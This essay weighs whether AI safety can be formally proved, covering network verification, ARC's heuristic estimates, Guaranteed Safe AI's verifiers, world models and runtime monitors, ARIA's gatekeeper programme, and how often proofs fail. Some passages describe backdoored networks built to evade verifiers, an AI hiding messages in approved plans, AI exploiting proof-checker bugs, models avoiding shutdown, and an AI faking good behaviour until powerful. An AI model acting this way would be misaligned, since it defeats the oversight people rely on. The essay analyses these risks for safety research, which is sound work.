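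Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound on a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. They also built networks to exploit this difference. One labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour in some of these networks.

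Somebody designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so they are weak evidence about accidental errors, which are usually small. But people want safety proofs partly to guard against hidden behaviour, and an attacker who knows which computers a company uses could plant such behaviour. Smaller discrepancies also arise without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

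Szász and colleagues think a proof could cover the running network if the computer always performs the operations in the same known order and the verifier follows that order and the computer's rounding rules. That would limit the reordering that helps make graphics processors fast. Software verifiers can also analyse the arithmetic directly, but they do not yet scale to large networks. The organisers of the 2026 competition specified the software for checking counterexamples and set aside borderline cases, which they acknowledged was a compromise.

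### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A verifier that splits cases makes no use of why the network works. Somebody who understood that could perhaps write a much shorter proof.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower limits on how often these models were right. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. For lists of four whole numbers below 64, there are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs, and each extra number in the list multiplies that total by 64.

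"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. Many use facts about how the models work to avoid checking most of the inputs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate understanding of the model gave stronger guarantees for the same proof length. The main obstacle was small errors with no visible pattern. Each was harmless, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction, and that worst-case total soon exceeds the quantity being bounded.

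Later work on larger models is less rigorous. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes certificates that a tiny change to a model's internal representation of the input will not change its output, for BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). Some certificates turned out to be false, so the researchers raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2, after which tests found no false ones among 450 cases. At one size of change, this cut the share of cases with a certificate from 54 to 40 per cent. Because the researchers adjusted the multiplier until tests found no errors, the certificates are useful evidence but not proofs.

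#### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, chose to replace proofs with what it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure and may be revised if someone notices structure it missed. Unlike a proof, it does not have to allow for every small error pointing in the same direction.

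*Competing with sampling* explains that ARC narrowed its aim in 2025 to doing better than random sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is poor at finding rare catastrophes. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is low enough, though someone still has to define a catastrophe.

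For a single ReLU unit, a calculated estimate can be more accurate than sampling. If the input x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(x) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random values of x is typically off by about 0.06. In a deep network, the sums that units receive no longer follow an exact bell curve, so the estimator also has to track how the shape of their distribution changes from layer to layer.

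In May 2026 ARC researchers reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that they could estimate the expected output of plain networks with wide layers and random weights "without running the model even once". For wide enough networks, their estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. The researchers do not know whether the approach can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks.

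Random weights are the easy case because they have no hidden structure that could make the calculation wrong. Training adds structure, which is what people want to know about. The researchers expect that estimates for trained networks will need information about how training went. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier ARC work on transformers of one to four layers, in which methods using the network's internals did better than simple sampling but worse than the best methods that only ran the model on chosen inputs.

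Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a type of mathematics problem by testing it, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks an explanation exists, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising computations eventually, but he puts the odds that finding one is practical below even. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. If ARC's approach fails, he expects a good chance of knowing within a year.

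Others have become less hopeful about complete explanations. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that could pay off within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to produce. The team was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The leader of another team described a similar change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A proof about all of a model's behaviour would have to cover the parts nobody understands, whereas a monitor can be valuable without a full explanation if it catches some bad behaviour.

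### Rice's theorem and the reply to it

Some people argue that proving an AI safe is impossible in principle, usually citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

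Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever leak a password. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then leaks a password. The new program leaks if and only if P eventually stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

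Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but the usual reply is that nobody needs to check every program. Engineers can write a program and its proof together, choosing a design that makes the proof possible, as the seL4 developers did. The theorem also allows a checker that approves only programs with a valid proof and rejects any it can't settle.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a network, because the pass always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs. Whether a single pass has a given property is therefore decidable, though checking may take impractically long. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent runs a network repeatedly with unlimited memory.

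For AI, the reply works only if developers choose designs that they can prove things about. Some evidence suggests that they could. In the 2026 competition, several tools solved all 32 problems about "two-level lattice" networks, a design with fast verification methods. Some of these networks had 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs. Developers can also train ordinary networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One image classifier trained in this way labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent would stay correct under changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design managed 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A company competing to build the most capable model has little reason to accept that loss of accuracy, so the reply deals with the objection from Rice's theorem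 but not with the commercial problem.

### Are the weights intractable?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, said that he liked formal verification but that many papers claimed too much for it. He argued that nobody can usefully reason about the weights of a modern model. Even a "very small" one with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can handle. Treating its arithmetic as exact simplifies the problem, but he called the resulting conclusions "completely irrelevant".

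The competition results support his main claim. The largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters, but the tools proved only that small changes to particular images would not alter the label, and they struggled with transformers of 76,000 parameters. The work on GPT-2 fell short of proof. Size is only part of the explanation, since the winning tool did better on VGG-16 than on transformers a thousandth of its size. The type of network, the range of inputs and the property also matter, so people might be able to prove some narrow property of a model with a few billion parameters.

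His claim about arithmetic is too strong. Rounding errors are often too small to change the network's answer when that answer scores far above the others, and a proof about the ideal network still rules out any failure that does not depend on rounding. Szász and colleagues showed that such a proof does not rule out deliberate sabotage. This is a serious limitation, but a fixed order of operations and a suitable verifier could remove it.

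AI may extend the limits he described. It has already written one of the two best verifiers, and it might be better than people at finding the structure in a network that makes a short proof possible. The proofs about Signal do not show that this will work, because programmers wrote Signal's code to follow a published design, and a trained network has no such design to guide the proof.

Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. He is just as sceptical of the main alternative, which is to check an AI's actions against a model of the world without proving anything about its weights.

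## Can the actions of an unproven AI be proved safe instead?

An AI can harm people only through its actions, so a proof about its weights may be unnecessary. Developers could leave the AI as opaque as it is today and allow an action only if a checker has a proof that the action's effects stay within agreed limits. This is the main modern reply to Dai, whose argument was about proofs that a design is friendly.

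### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed building safety limits into the equipment an AI would need to do damage. A DNA synthesiser, a drone or a data-centre chip would contain secure hardware that blocks any action until it has checked a proof that the action meets a formal specification. The AI could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. The checker can be very small, and one they mention has only 300 lines of Python.

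In their example, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. The design software, the synthesiser and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would run only certified AI programs. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to replace the AI itself. They thought neural networks were too messy to verify and proposed using them mainly for learning. Other AI systems would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached, known as proof-carrying code. This half of the plan requires a much better understanding of trained networks than anyone has yet.

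Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argued for this from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they concluded that a safety property with no proof must have a loophole, which a powerful AGI may find. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a property may lack a proof only because the axioms omit some fact about the real system. The loophole then exists only in a system that fits the axioms but differs from the real one. Even if the axioms describe a finite system completely, the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. A missing proof is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish that a loophole exists.

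A proof about a machine also has to match the machine as built. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A proof about the chip's intended design would not cover the added capacitor. They therefore list proofs about physical hardware, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the problems still to solve. Their scheme would also need mandatory worldwide standards for makers of sufficiently powerful hardware.

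### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024 with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 13 others. Their proposal keeps the checker but does not require anyone to turn the AI into readable code. Its three components are a verifier, a safety specification and a world model, which describes how the environment responds to the AI's outputs.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that an AI controls the cooling in a cold store for vaccines. Once an hour it can switch the cooling on or off, and it can do nothing else. Its task is to save electricity. The safety specification is that the temperature never goes above 8 °C. The world model has three rules:

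- With the cooling off, the temperature rises by between 0 and 2 degrees an hour.
- With the cooling on, the temperature never rises, and it falls by at least 1 degree an hour until it reaches 3 °C.
- The thermometer is accurate to within 0.3 degrees.

This is a sound overapproximation, a model that allows every outcome that can really happen and some that can't. The real rise depends on the weather, the stock and how often staff open the door. The model doesn't predict these, but its range is wide enough to cover their effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests handling human behaviour this way because a model of people that is both accurate and readable may be impossible.

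Now suppose that the thermometer reads 4.0 and the AI proposes to leave the cooling off for two hours. The verifier works out the highest temperature possible at each stage:

1. At the start, the store is at most 4.3 °C.
2. After one hour, it is at most 6.3 °C.
3. After two hours, it is at most 8.3 °C.

The verifier can't prove that the temperature stays within the limit, so it rejects the plan. If the AI instead proposes an hour off, an hour on and another hour off, the highest possible temperatures are 6.3, 5.3 and 7.3 °C, and the verifier approves. These three sums cover every combination of weather, stock and door openings that the model allows.

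However, the verifier also rejects some safe plans. If the store actually warms by 1.1 °C an hour that day, two hours without cooling would bring it to only 6.2 °C.

The AI should also be able to satisfy the specification completely. "Never go above 8 °C" qualifies, but "keep the vaccines as cold as possible" would always give the AI a reason to do more.

### How strong the guarantee is

Most real systems are too complicated for such a simple proof, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Applied to the cold store, the grades come to this:

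| Level | Method | What the engineers would know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–5 | Tests, from improvised ones to automated searches for failures | The tests they ran found no failure, or found some |
| 6–7 | A calculation that would eventually cover every case | An estimate of the risk that would become correct if the computer ran for ever |
| 8 | The same, with a known rate of progress | How much the calculation has not yet covered |
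| 9 | A sound bound | The risk is no higher than a stated figure, which may be zero, according to the model |
| 10 | A sound bound with a short proof | The same, and people can read and check the proof themselves |

The paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At every level, the guarantee is relative to the world model.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A rule that an agent may send only approved email templates comes close to level 5 because it concerns only what the agent sends.

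The highest level on the specification scale, level 7, is a complete account of everything people might want in every context. A full definition of friendliness would require roughly that. The cold store needs only level 3, a handwritten rule about one limited property.

### Monitors and backups

Suppose engineers judge that the world model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, perhaps because someone might wedge the door open. A plan that the verifier has approved for n hours then stays safe with a probability of at least (1 − 1/10,000)^n. This lower bound is 99.8 per cent for a day but only about 42 per cent for a year. It depends on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 10,000, which the proof does not support.

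A runtime monitor can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If the thermometer reads 4.0 and an hour later 7.0, the temperature has risen by at least 2.4 degrees, which the model rules out, so the monitor hands control to a simple backup that keeps the cooling on. The backup should depend on weaker assumptions than the AI's world model does, though this one would still fail if the cooling broke.

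*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, that also uses the backup to shorten the proofs. The verifier has to prove only that the backup could still keep the system safe after the AI's next step or two. In the cold store the backup can do this from any temperature up to 8 °C, because the temperature doesn't rise while the cooling is on. Checking one hour ahead is therefore enough:

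| Thermometer reading | Highest possible temperature after another hour without cooling | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 °C | 6.3 °C | The AI may leave the cooling off |
| 5.1 °C | 7.4 °C | The AI may leave the cooling off |
| 6.2 °C | 8.5 °C | The backup switches the cooling on |

The verifier refused to approve two hours without cooling in advance, but the AI has now had them because each new reading removed some of the uncertainty. Dickson objected that guarantees would cover only short periods, but that hardly matters for systems like this one.

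A backup controller matters more if no safe state is within reach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that people can't simply disable the controller of a moving car, so its backup has to be able to drive to safety. Some actions, such as releasing a virus, have no backup because nobody can undo them.

### Proofs about a model and facts about the world

Dickson's main objection was that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Among his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had verified that design bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof about the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. According to figures Dickson cited, about half of all Mars missions had failed, and software accounted for roughly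 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, if the causes simply add up, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, "the store warms by at most 2 degrees an hour" is accurate if the store never warms faster, even though it doesn't specify the temperature.

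Allowing for a range of possible behavior deals with the complaint that models are simplified, but not with the Mars example, where the danger lay in what the proof left out. The proof relies on the store never warming by more than 2 degrees an hour, and engineers can learn this only from measurements and from thinking about what might go wrong. If they overlook something, the model is no longer sound. They also can't keep widening the range until they feel sure. If the model allowed the cooling to fail at any time, the temperature might go above 8 °C whatever the AI did, and no plan would pass.

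A capable AI makes overlooked errors in the model more dangerous. The 1 in 10,000 calculation assumed that the AI's choices don't affect how often the model is wrong. But an AI that saves as much electricity as the verifier allows would keep the store close to 8 °C for much of the day. If staff had always kept it below 5 °C, they might never have noticed that the far corner is a degree warmer than the thermometer. The algorithm that turned a circuit board into a radio also exploited an overlooked effect.

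The defenders' example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to play well against people. The defenders acknowledge that nobody has certified a limit on how far this model can differ from reality, and a robot can be a good player even if it sometimes misses the ball. The example is evidence that rough models can support skilled action, but a guarantee is harder to support.

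They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people inspect and dispute them. This is true, and an advantage over assumptions hidden in training data. But a wrong assumption is just as dangerous if nobody spots it.

#### Measuring the starting point

Dickson also argued that a physical model is useless without detailed data about the present state of the world. In 2024 researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

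The defenders again reply that the model can use ranges. The verifier could handle the cold store without knowing the exact temperature because an initial error of 0.3 degrees didn't grow. In many systems, errors do grow. If the error doubled every hour, it would exceed 300 degrees after ten hours and the model would allow almost any temperature. The defenders accept this limit and recommend their approach only for systems where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

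#### Moving the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds objects that checking actions only moves the difficulty from the weights to the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can be much simpler than the AI that acts in it. The rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, and Euclid's axioms are far simpler than a program that proves theorems from them well. The paper accepts that only experience will show whether checking the weights or checking the actions is easier in a given field.

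Both examples support the reply because people invented their rules. Engineers know most of the rules of a power grid or a warehouse because people built those systems. They don't know most of the rules of a human body or an economy, so Hatfield-Dodds is probably right about those.

The paper also argues that dangerous AI systems would have to predict the world well to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an AI's predictions could come from a network that nobody can read, and then people would be trusting another unproven system.

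#### Messages hidden in approved plans

A clever AI might also hide messages in the plans it submits. The cold-store AI makes 24 on-or-off decisions a day, so if all the combinations were safe, it could send up to 24 bits a day to anyone who can see the log. Defenders suggest requiring a second proof that the approved answer is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI could then only give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. If this is too strict, the verifier could instead limit how much information the AI's choice can carry.

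This suits problems with a single best answer, such as finding the cheapest safe cooling schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It is harder to apply to designing a new drug or chip, where people want the AI because they don't know what a good answer looks like.

### The dispute over DNA screening

Both sides use DNA synthesis as a test case. Laboratories order custom DNA for research and medicine, and a screening system could refuse orders that might help make a dangerous pathogen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative limit. The AI would need a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

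Dickson considered proving an AI's actions safe far out of reach. He argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that nobody needs to predict what illness a virus would cause. A virus can infect people only if it can get into their cells, so a screening system could model that step alone and refuse any sequence unless it can rule out cell entry. This treats everything that might enter a human cell as dangerous, so it would also block some useful gene therapies.

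This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but someone would still have to prove that the model of cell entry never misses a case. The defenders themselves say the full scheme is too hard for current technology. The answer also covers only infection, whereas the 2024 paper's specification includes toxic substances, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

The same paper mentions a much more modest goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If people list the forbidden sequences and define exactly what counts as a match, this is a problem of software and hardware verification, and engineers can already do the software part. But the list would not include a pathogen that an AI had just invented. Much of the disagreement arises because Dickson attacked the broad promise, while its defenders answered with narrower ones.

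Dickson also complained that advocates promised failure rates of zero when engineers can offer only estimates. The defenders reply that there is an option between a promise of zero and an estimate, which is a proven upper limit, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15 °C. Such limits exist, but their size matters. If a screening system had an independent 1 per cent chance of approving each dangerous order, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learned from each refusal might do better.

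### What ARIA set out to build

Dalrymple (2023) suggested in a paper for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. ARIA gave the resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. The programme planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's decisions through only with a mathematical guarantee, and to try it on problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

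In November 2025, before the main trials, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the same abilities would soon be developed without ARIA's money. ARIA moved the funds to its open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

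ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the trials were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than general-purpose chat, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it, so it makes little difference if anybody can use an equally capable model directly.

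Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, added a political reason in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

These decisions weaken the hope that people would soon put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, but they aren't evidence against the mathematics, because ARIA called off the larger trials before running them.

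The reorganisation of August 2026 changed much less. ARIA merged Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that included the programme, into a new area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. It kept the whole remit and left all active funding unchanged.

#### Work under way

The programme runs until the end of 2027. Most of its funding for tools has gone to theory and software. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* list included Vanessa Kosoy's completed work on learning theory and continuing work on certificates by Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. A certificate is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that a system is safe. The certificates in the 2026 verification competition covered only very small systems.

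One team funded in the first phase of applications studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It was then working with industrial partners to build and test systems. This is early progress on modelling, which Dickson thought was the hardest part.

For cybersecurity, Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall. It could protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for messages that once travelled on dedicated wires. ARIA offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified security software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. The teams must state their assumptions about attackers and work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. As of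 November 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of the first round.

The precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers put verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries people. The components withstood sustained attack. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but the programme aimed to keep attackers out of the software, and proving that is much easier than proving that a helicopter will land safely.

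ARIA's new direction is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of protecting the things an AI might attack. It needs no agreement about how companies release their models, because a verified firewall works the same way no matter who built the AI it guards against.

### Which problems the approach suits

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for fields that are scientifically well understood, such as managing electricity grids, supply chains and some research processes. It advises against the approach for chatbots, because conversations can cover almost any subject and nobody can formally define a safe answer.

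It also advises against problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out. An electricity company cannot predict when one household will boil a kettle. But if each of a million households independently had an even chance of doing so, the total would almost always be within 0.3 per cent of half a million. Real households do not act independently, because many boil their kettles at half-time in the same football match, and a sound model has to allow for that.

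Defenders of this approach intend it for AI systems that could copy themselves onto other computers or help people cause large-scale harm, but could not discover and exploit new physics by reasoning alone. A more capable AI might find physical effects that no human modeller had known to include.

Even within the range, the defenders present their approach as safety engineering, not as a solution to alignment. They say it aims to contain a highly advanced AI while still getting useful work out of it, without trying to shape its goals. An AI with terrible goals could run the cold store without a single violation, but the proof would protect people only as long as the AI could do nothing except operate the switch.

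## How much confidence should a safety proof give?

Suppose a company has built an AGI and has a machine-checked proof that it meets a safety specification. The company can switch the AGI on or wait. If the argument for its safety is flawed, there may be no second attempt, so the company needs to know how likely a flaw is.

### From a proof to a probability

Physicists faced a similar question when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, let A mean that the argument is sound, and read P(X | A) as "the probability of X if A is true". Then

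P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a catastrophe follows one time in a thousand when the report is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

A safety proof for an AGI is sound, in this sense, only if four things are true. The probabilities here are invented:

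- The logic of the proof is correct (0.99).
- The specification rules out what people need it to rule out (0.5).
- The running system matches the one in the proof (0.8).
- The assumptions about the hardware and the world are true (0.9).

If the four are independent, A has a probability of 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.356. Suppose also that a catastrophe cannot happen if A is true and has a 20 per cent chance of happening if A is false. The risk is then 0.644 × 0.2, or about 12.9 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

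| Change | P(A) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 12.9% |
| The logic is certainly correct | 0.36 | 12.8% |
| The assumptions are certainly true | 0.40 | 12.1% |
| The system certainly matches the proof | 0.45 | 11.1% |
| The specification figure rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.57 | 8.6% |
| Backups cut the chance of catastrophe after a failure from 20% to 5% | 0.36 | 3.2% |

Perfect proof checking adds almost no confidence, because the logic was already the most reliable part of the safety argument. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how far people can trust proofs, quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's story of a similar case. A physicist asked him to check the calculation of whether a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming answered that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he could not vouch for the formulas, since nobody could have done experiments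 at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he only wanted the arithmetic checked.

Nobody knows the real figures for an AGI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough ones, arguing that risk managers usually have only imprecise, contested estimates and must choose anyway, since doing nothing is also an option. The table is more useful for comparing possible improvements than for predicting what will happen.

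The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ord and colleagues treated errors in calculation as independent of errors in theories and models, but did not treat theory errors and model errors as independent of each other. Similarly, a team that overlooks some effect of its AI on the world may leave it out of both the specification and the assumptions. If the four kinds of error coincided as often as possible, P(A) would be 0.5 and the risk 10 per cent. If they never coincided, P(A) would be 0.19 and the risk 16.2 per cent. The conclusion is much the same at either extreme.

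Using one figure of 20 per cent for every kind of failure is a bigger simplification. If a proof skips a step but its theorem is true, the mistake does no harm. A gap in the specification is more dangerous, because a capable AI may find and use it.

### How often published mathematics is wrong

*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport 2022) uses 84 reviews by the algebraist George Bergman, who read the papers he reviewed unusually carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error, and that in 11 of those cases the result itself was wrong.

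Lamport warned that the papers were not a random sample and all came from Bergman's own field. He was reassured that his classification of the first 51 reviews agreed with the one he had made about 25 years earlier. But he had settled a borderline case to match the earlier total, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Larger counts exist, but they are less reliable. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used AI to look for errors in tens of thousands of papers and reported error rates of 3.6 to 13.6 per cent, depending on the field. People did not systematically check what the AI flagged, and the paper gives the rate for category theory as both 0 and 6.1 per cent.

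Bergman's reviews fit a pattern described in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, in which proofs are often wrong but their theorems usually turn out to be true. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal that published such reviews, reportedly thought that perhaps half of new proofs were wrong, although most new results were true. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and only one paper could not be repaired.

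If this were also true of AI safety, a design with a flawed safety proof would usually still be safe. But mathematicians seem to do well because they have a trained sense of which statements are probably true. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, suspects that this sense works only within a person's own field and sees little sign of it in risk assessment. Nobody has been able to develop it for AGI designs, because nobody has seen which ones turn out to be safe.

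AI-written mathematics also contains errors. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the work to be right or repairable, but he worried about the results that no computer had checked.

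Even the checked proofs are not certain to be correct. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that AI models have found bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, that let them pass off defective proofs as correct. It still says a checked proof is much more likely to be correct than a long informal one. A confidence of 0.99 in the logic therefore seems reasonable.

The evidence on specifications is less comforting. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-month project to translate the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. The team reviewed every translation and then had AI models audit them. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases the published theorem was false as printed, usually because it left out a trivial condition. One fails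 when a certain quantity equals 1, because the logarithm of that quantity is then 0.

Experts got 22 per cent of their formal statements wrong, even after careful review. They were translating existing written claims and could ask the people who wrote them what they meant. An estimate of 0.5 for a first specification of friendliness is therefore not obviously too pessimistic. But nobody had reported another mistake in the 50 statements between their release in August and the October paper, so AI audits may improve specifications quickly when there is a text to compare them with.

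### Whether testing would expose a wrong proof

Dai's third premise was that testing is less likely to expose a mistaken proof of friendliness than a mistaken proof of security. How much this matters depends on how often a wrong specification would cause visible failures in tests.

The same clean test record justifies more confidence if the tests were more likely to expose a wrong specification. Suppose the specification has a 0.5 chance of being right, and that an AI with the right specification always passes. If the tests would expose a wrong specification 90 per cent of the time, a clean record raises the chance that it is right to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, and the overall risk falls from 12.9 to 7.0 per cent. If they would expose it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to only 0.53 and the risk falls to only 12.5 per cent.

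Some faults do show up in weak systems. The 2025 models that avoided being shut down did so in a harmless experiment, where people could study the behaviour and change the instructions. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a theory's predictions about small, common accidents with what happens, because a theory that gets those wrong is unlikely to be right about rare disasters. Developers could do the same with minor AI failures.

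Such tests would not catch an AI that faked good behaviour until it was powerful, so the premise holds for that case. But developers can also expose a wrong proof without running the AI. Soares and colleagues found the faults in their shutdown button by working through the formula. AI can now do some of this work. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents agents that translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean and report any step that fails. The agents were tested on three published papers without seeing the later corrections, and in each one they found the known error and further problems. In one paper, a condition that the authors had taken for granted failed for some of the cases they claimed to cover. Their own correction came seven years after the paper.

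Checkers also make mistakes. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an early review that seemed to find an error in a proof about quantum information. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers withdrew the criticism.

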